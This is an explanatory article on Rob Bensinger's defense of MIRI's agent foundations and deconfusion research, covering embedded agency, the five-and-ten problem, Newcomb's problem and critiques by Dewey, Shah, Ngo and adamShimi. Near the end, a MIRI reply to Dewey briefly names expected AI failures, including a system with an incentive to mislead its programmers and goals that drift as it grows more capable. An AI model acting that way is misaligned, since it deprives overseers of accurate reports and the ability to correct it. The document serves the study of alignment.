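# Rob Bensinger's defense of MIRI's agent foundations and deconfusion research

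## What were agent foundations and deconfusion, and what was Bensinger's part in them?

Agent foundations is research into what reasoning, deciding and pursuing goals are, for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The name comes from the first research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the danger from smarter-than-human AI, which published the agenda in 2014. Many of MIRI's critics know the core of the agenda by an older name, highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Most of the work is mathematics and philosophy on questions such as how an idealized agent should choose, or what probability it should give to a theorem it has not yet proved. MIRI hoped this work would help people safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can reason and act across most domains at least as well as people. The connection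 was not obvious to outsiders, and Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, has spent years explaining it.

### Bensinger's role

Bensinger joined MIRI in 2013. According to his MIRI staff biography, his job is to communicate background information and updates about the institute's research and strategy. His colleagues produced most of the theorems and technical papers. His posts on the MIRI blog include research newsletters, one of which pointed readers to a colleague's write-up of the motives for HRAD. His posts on the discussion site LessWrong include MIRI's 2024 end-of-year update and a philosophical essay called "When is a mind me?".

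He also argues with critics, often at length and point by point. In August 2021 he posted the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion he took part in with people at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He sometimes concedes a point, and in 2026 he apologized for a "sloppy" criticism of people around Open Philanthropy and the AI company Anthropic. By his own count, he had then been at MIRI for 13 years. He states on his forum profile that his posts reflect his own views unless he indicates otherwise, though he adds that he and his employer "agree about an awful lot".

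A post under Bensinger's name may paraphrase someone else, so it may not show what he himself thinks. He wrote one of his most popular posts from notes by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. Another sets down a point that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wanted to broadcast.

Bensinger's editing is harder to trace, but one forum comment offers some evidence of it. The fullest statement of the agenda is "Embedded Agency", by the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant later commented that he believed the text had "no mention of AI at all" before it went through editing with Bensinger. He was arguing that MIRI had always been interested in agents generally, and that its ideas tended to sound more like AI research by the time they were published. Garrabrant was writing from memory and did not list what Bensinger changed, but the published version does open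 with an invitation to imagine designing an AI system.

### What the agenda studied

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes a short description of the agenda that Bensinger gave in 2021. He described its common theme as extending existing formal models of agents to an agent that is inside its environment and has to reason about itself as it reasons about other physical things. This means dropping the simplifying assumptions that the agent knows every deductive consequence of its beliefs and that the agent and its environment affect each other only through simple, stable, known input and output channels.

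In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate both assumptions with Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game, he knows what every sequence of button presses would do. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

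A robot called Emmy has none of these advantages, because she lives in the world she is trying to change. The world is bigger than her head, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She can also know the rules of a system without knowing what follows from them, just as a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it gives every theorem a probability of 1, whether or not anyone has proved it.

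A system may also receive information through channels its designers didn't intend. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an experiment in which a search algorithm was meant to evolve an oscillating circuit. Instead, it used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up and amplify oscillating signals from nearby computers.

The best-known formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, developed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed. It weights each program that could generate such an environment by 2 to the power of minus the program's length, so that simpler worlds count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Because AIXI is itself uncomputable, it cannot represent a world that contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant say they feel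 they understand how Alexei works when they look at AIXI, and they want the same kind of understanding for Emmy.

They divide the task into four subproblems, and treat logical uncertainty as part of the second, as Garrabrant also did in MIRI's *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018). It has enough of a literature of its own to deserve a separate line:

- Decision theory: what makes a choice the right one, when the agent's choice is one more fact about the world it is modelling, and when that world may contain copies of the agent or people who can predict it.
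- Embedded world-models: how an agent can usefully model a world much larger than itself, given that the exact truth is not among the hypotheses it can hold.
- Logical uncertainty: how to assign probabilities to facts that follow from what one already knows but has not yet worked out.
- Robust delegation: how an agent can create a successor more intelligent than itself, or improve itself, and have good reason to trust that the result will serve the original goals.
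- Subsystem alignment: how an agent can avoid containing parts that work against it, such as a sub-agent set to earn money for some larger purpose that ends up pursuing only the money.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against taking the divisions too seriously. For example, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of the agent, and then the agent no longer has clear input and output channels either.

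### The five-and-ten problem

In one puzzle from the decision theory part of this research, for example, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the $10, but it is hard to write down a general method of choosing that reliably picks the $10 when the agent can reason about its own workings.

An agent chooses by comparing what would happen under each action it could take. Soares and Fallenstein had already explained why this is awkward for a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, so to evaluate the others it needs a rule for constructing a world in which it acts differently. Ordinary conditional probability does not provide one. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action, which is zero divided by zero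 if the agent knows it will not take that action.

Demski and Garrabrant then try logic in place of probability, using two short programs. The universe, U, pays out whatever the agent takes: 5 if the agent, A, outputs 5, and 10 if A outputs 10. The agent has the source code of both programs. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of this form, where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10:

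(if A = 5, then U = *x*) and (if A = 10, then U = *y*)

If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. This is surprising because the procedure looks sensible, and one would expect the search to find no such proof and the agent to take the $10.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It states that a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", for some statement P, can also prove P itself. With □ for "it is provable that", this is □(□P → P) → □P. Now let P be the absurd sentence "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0".

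1. Suppose that P is provable. Then the agent, given enough time, finds a proof of it.
2. P has *x* = 5 and *y* = 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe pays out 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent did not take the $10, so "A = 10" is false. In formal logic, an "if … then" sentence whose first part is false counts as true whatever its second part is; logicians call it vacuously true. So "if A = 10, then U = 0" is true, and the whole of P is true.
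5. Steps 1 to 4 establish that if P is provable, then P is true. They rely only on the source code of the two programs, so the agent's own proof system can go through them as well.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P, with no supposition attached.
7. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

(At step 4 the published text gives "the universe outputting 5" as the thing that follows from the false premise. The proof needs 0, which follows just as well.)

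The agent has made no logical error. It could also prove "if A = 10, then U = 10" directly from the universe's code, and the two sentences do not contradict each other, because A is never 10. The mistake is to treat either sentence as a prediction of what would happen if the agent took the $10. In logic, "if P, then Q" only rules out P being true while Q is false. To choose, the agent needs a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if it took an action that it may not in fact take, and the proof search does not supply one. Demski and Garrabrant call what it does supply a spurious counterfactual. They add that the agent's code makes taking the $10 logically impossible, and that most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover impossible suppositions. More thinking will not help the agent, and neither will experience, since it never takes the $10 and so never sees the result.

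They admit to cheating slightly by having the program treat the two bills differently. It needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. An agent that treated the bills alike and acted on the shortest proof it found would take the $10 in this simple world. But if the universe program is rewritten to do the same thing in a harder-to-predict way, the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly do, and the agent can go wrong again.

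Demski and Garrabrant argue later in *Embedded Agency* that a little uncertainty about what the agent will do makes the counterfactual well defined but not sensible, so the problem remains even if no real agent is certain of its own actions. Their example, for which they cite a 2017 piece by Bensinger, is an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent then expects going right to turn out terribly, because an agent that goes right is probably broken. If that is why it always goes left, its reasoning is flawed.

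The decision theory part first appeared on LessWrong as Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018). A commenter there proposed giving every action a tiny probability that never reaches zero. Garrabrant replied that this would make the agent actually try each action occasionally, and that some actions, such as shutting itself off, cannot be undone. The two debated further cases, including one with a twin running the same code, but did not settle the matter.

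In that thread, Bensinger reposted an exchange from MIRI's blog that may be the easiest introduction to the problem. A reader, Konstantin Surkov, had objected that a human can reason about their own actions and take the $10 without any trouble, and asked what was left to formalize. Demski asked him to imagine knowing that he will take the $10, and then to consider what would happen if he took the $5. He might conclude something absurd, such as that he would have to be blind. This does no harm, because he is taking the $10 anyway. The agent in the puzzle, however, takes the $5 and has absurd beliefs about taking the $10. Demski granted that a human would find it hard to get stuck this way, but claimed that formal reasoners get stuck quite easily once they model themselves fully as parts of the world.

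That claim is about the state of the theory, and the five-and-ten problem supports it well. The problem is not evidence that any practical system behaves like this, and MIRI was not proposing to build a system that searches for proofs. Bensinger wrote in his *Comment on decision theory* that such puzzles are valuable because they expose holes in the current understanding of what high-quality reasoning is.

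### Deconfusion and the alternative

MIRI calls filling such holes deconfusion. The standard definition is in Soares's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), which Bensinger posted to LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). According to a footnote, several MIRI staff wrote the text together, and Soares's byline means that he endorses it and wrote a good part of it.

Deconfusion, in Soares's words, means being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty he no longer was, though he was not as good a mathematician as they were, because Georg Cantor and others had since worked out coherent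 concepts that he could learn. Deconfusion appealed to MIRI largely because once somebody has done the work, other people can use the result, including the people who end up building AGI.

Soares thought that words like "optimization" and "aiming" were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700. He wrote that if pressed to say what he meant by them, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. He noted that nobody worries about a Go program taking over the world, partly because it reasons only about the board, but he could not say exactly what it would mean for a system to reason about the real world. The five-and-ten problem shows a similar confusion in the phrase "what would happen if I did this", which seems clear until someone tries to write it into a program.

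Deconfusion research may produce a formal theory, but Rice and Manheim point out that the case for it does not depend on one. People who are much less confused than before might be better at noticing and fixing safety problems even without one. This makes the goal more attainable, but it also makes progress harder to judge. Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, people had to judge progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations.

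The main alternative was prosaic alignment, which tries to align AGI on the assumption that it will be built with roughly today's machine learning methods. This approach is associated with Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. A commenter on Bensinger's LessWrong post said the two sides differed over whether AGI and its safety would take many fundamental new insights or none, and asked whether someone who was unsure could support both kinds of work. Soares wrote that even major strides in making current systems more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice". The new lines of research that MIRI began in 2017 therefore sought a different foundation from gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which companies train neural networks.

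## Why study decision theory if no AI will be built from it?

Bensinger explained that MIRI studied decision theory to fill the holes in people's understanding that its puzzles expose, not to make AGI systems "decision-theoretic, whatever that would involve". He made this point in *Comment on decision theory*, which he posted on social media in 2017 and on the AI Alignment Forum in 2018. Some readers had thought MIRI expected someone to build an AGI by writing down a decision theory and running it, an understandable mistake, since so many of the puzzles concern what an agent should do.

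Bensinger restated the case in August 2021, in comments on *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, a post by the alignment researcher adamShimi (2021). adamShimi had the impression that MIRI's older work aimed to solve every relevant philosophical problem mathematically and then implement the answers. Bensinger replied that HRAD "has always been about deconfusion", though he agreed that MIRI had done "a terrible job of articulating this". By his account, MIRI had tried to sketch how one might align an AGI, immediately run into silly-looking problems with self-reference and counterfactuals, and wanted to resolve them quickly so it could return to the sketch.

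### The argument step by step

Together, the two statements give roughly the following argument. The numbering is not Bensinger's, and neither statement spells out premise 5.

1. People do not yet understand some basic parts of good reasoning. Bensinger's examples are counterfactuals, coordination between agents, and updatelessness, which means acting on the plan one would have chosen before learning anything about one's situation.
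2. An AGI will have to do this kind of reasoning, whatever its developers build it from. Its code need not look like decision theory, just as a system can reason about probabilities without its code looking like probability theory.
3. Developers who do not understand a kind of reasoning are "flying blind" when they build a system that does it. To a large extent they cannot tell in advance which classes of design are promising, predict how safe or capable a particular design will be, or trace a fault to its root cause.
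4. Less confused developers might find it easier to steer toward kinds of AGI that they can align. They would want to understand what cognitive work the system is doing internally, to ensure that none of its computing power goes to problems nobody intended it to solve, and to keep the amount of thinking it puts into a task, adjusted for quality, within some bound.
5. Research on the puzzles makes people less confused.

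So the research is worth doing, even though no AGI design will look like decision theory.

For premise 2, Bensinger quotes Soares, who treats the whole problem of AI as a search for an input that gives a large output from a function f : Q → R. The input is the AI's next action, encoded as a rational number, and the output is a real number for how good the universe is if the AI takes that action. The AI cannot calculate f for every action, so it has logical uncertainty about the outputs. Researchers also need decision theory to settle which function f is, meaning what "if the AI takes that action" refers to when the AI will in fact do something else. The agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong because it has the wrong f, even though it searches competently.

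Premise 3 changed between the two statements. In the earlier one, not understanding counterfactuals is itself the handicap. In 2021, Bensinger called confusion about decision theory "a sign" that people are probably not in a position to find good approaches efficiently. If the puzzles are only symptoms of a deeper confusion, someone could solve one and be no better placed to design an AGI, much as a student can memorize an exam answer without understanding the subject. The 2021 version therefore needs a stronger premise 5, because the research has to address whatever produces the puzzles.

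The *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, which Bensinger posted five days before adamShimi's post, gives some evidence of how far the research had got by then. In it, Demski said that nearly everyone who had thought hard about the subject agreed that an agent controls the policy of all agents that sufficiently resemble it, and not just its own individual action. He said that updatelessness and the treatment of counterfactuals, both of which Bensinger had listed as confusing, were still debated. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy then asked how to tell who resembles whom, for example how many extra votes a person effectively casts by voting in a presidential election. Demski suggested asking how strongly one's own decision correlates with other people's, with an ad hoc adjustment for forgetting some of what one knows.

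### A theory that recommends replacing itself

Premise 1 needs evidence that people are confused about good reasoning, not just that some puzzles are hard. Bensinger gave his fullest evidence in November 2019, in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. In a discussion of why academic philosophers were unenthusiastic about MIRI's decision theory, he wrote that MIRI's main worry had never been that developers would build the wrong decision theory into an AI. He suspected that people had misunderstood something basic about decision-making, because the standard theories recommend such odd and inconsistent behavior.

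His main target was causal decision theory, the dominant theory in academia, which tells an agent to choose the action with the best causal consequences. In one of his examples, a version of Newcomb's problem, an agent sees two open boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is very reliable, but 1% of the time it leaves the second box empty whatever it predicted.

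Suppose the agent can choose a rule before the predictor makes its prediction. A rule of always taking only the second box earns an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. An agent that always takes both boxes will find the second one empty and get $1,000. Under causal decision theory, the agent should choose the first rule, since adopting it now will cause the predictor to fill the second box. But once the boxes' contents are fixed, the agent should take both under the same theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory and can foresee such problems would therefore rewrite itself to follow a different theory.

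A commenter with some sympathy for causal decision theory did not think this refuted the theory. He noted that utilitarians often accept that people will do more good if they don't reason as utilitarians in daily life, and few philosophers think this proves utilitarianism false. He also pointed out that under MIRI's preferred theories, an agent should sometimes do something that will definitely make things worse, such as leaving the $1,000 behind even after finding the second box empty. He doubted that learning which decisions are rational would reveal much about how decision-making works.

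Bensinger answered the first two points at length. For example, he argued that a rule that pays $1 million in 99% of cases is worth following in the other 1% too. On the third, he said MIRI was looking for generalizations about good reasoning and did not much care about picking an algorithm to install in an AI. He wrote that correct reasoning could even arise in an AGI incidentally, provided the system ended up safe and nothing obscured the properties that matter for aligning it.

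The exchange supports premise 1 fairly well, because two careful people disagreed about a problem that takes four sentences to state, and each could point to something strange in the other's theory. It supports premise 3 much less, since neither described a mistake that an AI developer would make from not knowing the answer.

### Probability, rockets and chess

Bensinger supports premise 3 mostly by comparison. He grants that someone might build a probabilistic reasoner through enough trial and error without understanding probability theory, and notes that evolution "built" humans that way. But he argues that such a builder would have little foresight.

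He gives no numbers, but an invented example illustrates his point. A team builds a detector that raises an alarm for 90% of positive cases and falsely for 9% of negative ones. The team tunes it on data in which half the cases are positive. Out of 10,000 cases, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms are right. The team then deploys it where only 1% of cases are positive. Out of 10,000 cases, the 100 positives now produce 90 correct alarms and the 9,900 negatives produce 891 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are right.

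Nothing inside the detector has changed. A team that worked purely by trial and error would discover the drop after deployment and might waste weeks looking for a bug. A team that knew some probability theory could have predicted it from Bayes' theorem. If *s* is the share of positive cases that set off the alarm, *f* the share of negative cases that do, and *p* the share of all cases that are positive, then the share of alarms that are right is

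*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The formula also shows that the team has to cut the false alarm rate from 9% to about 0.09% to get back to 91% when only 1% of cases are positive. Catching more of the positive cases would hardly help.

This example supports premise 3 well because the theory helps with prediction and diagnosis even though nobody built the detector from it. The formula holds for a neural network as well as for a blood test. But the example works because probability theory is finished and exact. Nobody has a comparable formula for counterfactuals, and the example doesn't show that one exists. A careful team could also have caught the problem by testing on realistic data first, so the theory is most valuable where such a test is impossible or a failed test would be a disaster.

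The comparison with rockets is similar. Designing a rocket looks nothing like discovering that gravity follows an inverse square law, but engineers who know the law will have a "vastly easier time". For instance, they can work out before anyone has built an engine that an object needs a speed of about 11 kilometers per second to escape from the Earth's surface. But everyone already knows that gravity is the main thing a rocket has to overcome, while the comparison simply assumes that counterfactuals are as central to AGI, which is the point in dispute.

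Decision theory research could also help people build more capable AI, just as understanding gravity helps an engineer build a better rocket. According to Rice and Manheim, Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has argued that HRAD could do net harm if it helped people build AGI sooner or advanced AI capabilities faster than AI safety, and he gave this as a reason for giving up decision theory research himself. Bensinger's comparisons don't address this worry, because they are all about making a system that works. Only premise 4, on steering toward designs that people can align, connects the research to safety in particular.

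Bensinger added the chess comparison in 2021. He wrote that someone confused about whether chess is computable is in a poor position to steer efficiently toward good designs for a chess program. Chess is computable because the game is finite, so a program could in principle search every line of play to the end. No real computer could search them all, and a designer who understands both facts knows to look for good shortcuts. A designer who suspects that chess needs some non-mechanical insight may not look for them. This fits his claim that confusion is a sign of being in a poor position, since a person who doubts that chess is computable probably has a poor grasp of what a program is. But most of the work of building a strong program remains after the confusion is resolved.

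### Which case for the research is this?

Part of the trouble in judging this argument is that people have defended HRAD on different grounds, and critics have not always attacked the one that MIRI relied on. Rice and Manheim separate four cases:

| Case | What the research has to deliver | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that is useful for AI safety | Wei Dai, about decision theory |
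| Deconfusion | Less confusion about minds and agency, with or without an exact theory | Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski and Bensinger |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an aligned AGI from the ground up | Demski, who expects this to be possible but does not necessarily claim to be working toward it |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly how any given agent will act | John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher outside MIRI |

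Precise specification and prediction are both special cases of deconfusion, and Rice and Manheim explain the difference with logical quantifiers. Precise specification requires that people can satisfactorily understand and predict what at least one advanced AI system will do, and the developers are free to choose which one. Prediction requires the same for every system, including one that somebody else built by opaque methods.

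Bensinger's 2018 comment has been classified as deconfusion, and his wording supports that. He wanted developers to understand "roughly what counterfactuals are and how they work", and said explicitly that this understanding would not get anyone to AGI.

Bensinger's own view was a little broader. The paper grew out of a forum post by riceissa (2020), *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, which covered every case except incidental utility. In a comment on that post, Bensinger doubted that anyone could achieve prediction in the critical period when AGI is a new technology, but said deconfusion and precise specification both sounded approximately right. His own summary of those two cases left out building an agent from the ground up and described deconfusion through mathematics. He said that people can use mathematics to understand reasoning better, and that doing so will probably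 improve their informal descriptions of reasoning and probably show them that some of their concepts were wrong. He added that he had not checked this description with any MIRI researchers, and that they disagreed about how the world was most likely to get aligned AGI. A year later, in his comments to adamShimi, he said that trying to write down a perfectly aligned AGI from scratch seemed "super doomed" to him.

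As Rice and Manheim define the deconfusion case, people who make it also believe there is no hope of aligning AI without becoming less confused. Bensinger makes a weaker claim in his premises, that confusion makes the job harder and that clarity might make it easier. This is enough to show that the research is useful, but not that it should come before everything else. He did think conceptual progress was crucial, and he was as pessimistic about prosaic alignment as about writing down an AGI from scratch. But to show that it is crucial, he needs to show that the alternatives fail, and his five premises do not show that.

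### Too many steps from a real system

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that a rough theory of reasoning would be too far removed from real AI systems to make them safer. *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, breaks the objection into three premises. The first is that people can hardly ever use a fairly imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it. The second is that AGI is two levels above MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), with machine learning in between. The third is that MIRI's theories will always be imprecise.

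Shah's reasoning comes from software. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the machine code underneath. Because each layer is so dependable, engineers can stack enough of them to build a search engine that nobody could explain in terms of logic gates. A rough theory, such as an account of why England had an industrial revolution before other countries, can support conclusions about closely related matters, but people cannot stack further theories on top of it.

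He considers some deconfusion important. In his comments on riceissa's post, he gave the example of people seeing through the idea that "we could just unplug" an AGI. That idea is directly about AGI, so an imprecise understanding of it is good enough. His impression was that HRAD is not directly about AGI safety, and that its benefits depend on whether a better understanding of reasoning later helps somebody.

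Two other commenters offered partial answers. David Manheim disputed the definition of a precise theory as one that people can build several levels on. He argued that the test should be whether they can tell how much accuracy they lose as they move away from the theory. Economists often do better with a model of perfectly rational people, which they know to be wrong, because they have some idea how wrong it is. Vanessa Kosoy, who does theoretical work on AI safety, described a modest goal of having enough theory to model every way an AI could fail, and then arguing informally that a given algorithm avoids those failures. She compared this to mathematical measures of a learning system's flexibility, which help people reason about overfitting (learning the quirks of the training data) even when they can't calculate the measures in practice. Shah liked her plans better than HRAD because they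 were about the system that people would eventually build. Kosoy replied that HRAD was relevant to her program too, for example because an AI may need a theory of counterfactuals to translate what its user knows into its own terms.

Bensinger did not reply to Shah there. He also did not address the objection in Shlegeris's thread or in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, where he discussed only terminology and what MIRI's main paper on the subject had meant to claim. But his premises suggest a reply. He wants the research to influence which kind of AGI people try to build, and a rough idea may be enough to rule out a bad approach even if nobody can build anything on it.

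That reply works better for some of his goals than for others. Rough concepts might well help someone looking inside a system recognize what kind of thinking it is doing. But developers can't keep the "quality-adjusted" amount of thinking within a bound unless they can measure it, and a rough idea of what thinking is won't let them do that. Shah's objection also weakens the comparisons. riceissa noticed that probability theory and rockets both suggest a precise theory, while Bensinger never says in his comment that MIRI expects one. If the research produces something much less precise than Newton's law, the law's usefulness is poor evidence that the research will help.

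### Other ways to become less confused

In the same comments, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, said he was very excited about deconfusion and about finding imprecise theories of intelligence, but not about reaching them through precise technical research. He wanted HRAD to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. Rice and Manheim also cite him for the argument that machine learning safety research involves some deconfusion too, so HRAD may not be the best way to get it. Ngo said that some of his earlier criticisms had missed what mattered to the people doing the work, and that he did not know how much they would disagree with this one.

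He has since moved toward MIRI's side. In a later forum comment, he wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now held something very close to the "realism about rationality" he had once criticized. He summarized that dispute as being about how much people can learn about the AGIs they are worried about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence.

Bensinger did not answer Ngo's objection directly in any of these discussions, but he had given part of an answer in Shlegeris's thread in 2019. He argued there that academic decision theorists should spend more time writing algorithms that satisfy their rules, because doing so had repeatedly clarified what the rules recommend in particular dilemmas and had helped with related problems such as logical uncertainty. The five-and-ten problem supports his argument.

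This is a reason to do some of the work formally. It does not show that formal work reduces confusion faster than cognitive science or experiments on trained systems would, and Bensinger made no such comparison. Also, in most of his examples, mathematics exposes a confusion but does not remove it. One exception, which he gave in 2021, is Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect, which he called an achievement of deconfusion and not mere formalization. adamShimi agreed, but noted that Garrabrant's later work at MIRI had cast doubt on some of Pearl's assumptions.

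## Why not work on the neural networks that companies actually build?

A critic can agree with MIRI that people are confused about reasoning and still think its research won't help. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, took roughly this position in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for HRAD, partly in conversation with MIRI. He agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they have a description of what it is doing that makes them confident in it, but he doubted that HRAD would supply one.

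### Dewey's estimate

Dewey thought HRAD was aiming for what he called complete axiomatic descriptions. These are sets of axioms that fully cover some aspect of reasoning, which researchers choose because the axioms or their consequences seem desirable in themselves. He thought there was about a 25% chance that HRAD would be applicable to advanced AI.

One reason was the lack of a precedent. AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that AIXI uses, are very close to this kind of work, but Dewey had found no case of anyone using such a theory to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker case for HRAD than the one MIRI was making.

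He also worried that developers would have to approximate the ideal theory and that the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive, though he said he had not gathered evidence on this. The theory's concepts might also fit neural networks badly. A network that learns to predict its next input could in principle be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that description might not help an engineer understand how the network works or how it could fail.

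Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of HRAD, and Dewey counted this against it. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisors to review MIRI's papers, and the reviews were mostly unfavorable. Dewey acknowledged that MIRI's unusual style and distance from academia explained some of this. But researchers had taken up other topics MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction from its operators).

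Dewey noticed a counterexample to his own reasoning. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had endorsed it. He trusted a handful of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work. He had no such group to weigh against the unfavorable reviews of HRAD, so it seems reasonable that he treated the two differently.

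Based on these considerations, he estimated about a 20% chance that mature HRAD work would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment research were done. He put 75% on other research being more promising, especially what he called learning to reason from humans. In that approach, developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed.

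This approach, which Dewey based largely on Paul Christiano's writing, does not need perfect imitation. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of an AI killing them. A system unsure whether people would approve of its reasoning could ask them. If the approach did need HRAD, Dewey thought that failures in earlier systems would probably reveal this, though he was fairly sure that some failures would appear only in very capable ones.

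Dewey's final estimate was 10%, and he gave no formula for it. If HRAD could help only where the alternatives failed, and the two questions were independent, the result would be 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. The higher figure makes sense if HRAD is more likely to be useful when learning from humans runs into trouble, and Dewey said that such trouble would make him more optimistic about HRAD. Even at 10%, he wanted MIRI to continue the work at about its existing size, since few other people would fund it.

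Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the systems of 2017. The most capable systems are still neural networks, so by his own reasoning that figure should now be lower.

### MIRI's replies to Dewey

In the comments, Soares accepted Dewey's summary of the case for HRAD as decent, but objected to the claim that even minor mistakes in an AI's design were likely to be catastrophic. He wrote that an AGI's code did not have to be free of bugs, and that a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working. He was worried about early design choices that look small but later make a system extremely difficult to align. He compared these to a choice made by the designers of the programming language C in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, and this was still causing security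 holes decades later.

On the lack of precedent, Soares said AIXI had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred to compare HRAD with the work of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes. He argued that Bayesian justifications are useful in machine learning and that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably be useful in similar ways.

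This answers the narrow point well. Probability theory does carry over to neural networks, and most HRAD problems, like probability theory, concern one aspect of reasoning rather than a whole agent. But Soares picked his examples from theories that had already succeeded. Dewey was estimating how likely a new theory was to succeed, and a list of past successes is little help with that without a list of the failures.

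Dewey was still unsure whether HRAD was supposed to address particular ways that an AI could fail, and he asked for examples. A second reply from MIRI's side, probably by Bensinger, named several kinds of failure that MIRI expected. For example, the function that a system optimizes might match the intended one while the system is weak but differ from it as the system becomes more capable, or a system might have an incentive to mislead its programmers. According to the reply, there was usually no simple relationship between one open problem and one failure. MIRI expected the research to help "in a gestalt way" with many of them, because developers who understood topics such as counterfactual reasoning would understand the first AGI systems better in general. Bensinger's *Comment on decision theory*, from the same year, makes a similar argument.

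Dewey wrote that he was thinking about how to respond. Neither reply addressed learning to reason from humans, although that comparison had halved his estimate. Soares had offered only a few quick responses and said the two organizations were still discussing the rest.

### If AGI is prosaic

In August 2021, adamShimi put a blunter version of the objection to Bensinger. He thought prosaic AGI was one of the best bets, in which case "what matters is aligning neural nets". He also thought it unlikely that anyone would finish formalizing the relevant philosophy before neural networks reached AGI, and some people doubted that it could be formalized at all.

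After Bensinger replied that HRAD was about deconfusion, adamShimi asked why it was wrong to see the work as an attempt to build a perfectly rational AGI more than an aligned one. Bensinger answered that perfect rationality would be an odd goal, because nobody can achieve it and rationality does not guarantee good outcomes.

He also rejected the choice between prosaic alignment and writing down a perfect AGI. Both seemed equally doomed to him, and he preferred approaches that were "neither prosaic nor perfectly-neat-and-tidy". He gave an example of work that was hard to classify: the lines of research MIRI began in 2017, in which staff ran software experiments outside the current machine learning paradigm. He suggested sorting research on two scales, one from prosaic to novel AI and the other from whiteboards to code. He placed himself far toward novel AI, though not as far as in 2015, and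 said this was separate from whether the next bottleneck called for whiteboards or code.

The two scales usefully separate working on theory from doubting neural networks, which critics often treated as one position. But the scales do not address the case where companies do build AGI from neural networks. Somebody would then have to align those networks, however poor the prospects, unless the companies could be persuaded to wait or build something else. Bensinger also gave no argument in this exchange for calling prosaic alignment doomed, so a reader who did not already share his pessimism had little reason to adopt it.

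### The dispute over experiments

The argument became more heated that November, in the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an edited transcript of a chat from early September. Yudkowsky had praised a few researchers and described most other work on alignment as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". In what he called a rant, adamShimi replied that MIRI's leaders dismissed nearly everyone else's work even though their own agenda bore only very indirectly on alignment, and that they had kept to it through the big improvements in deep learning. He wanted them to try to solve alignment with neural networks.

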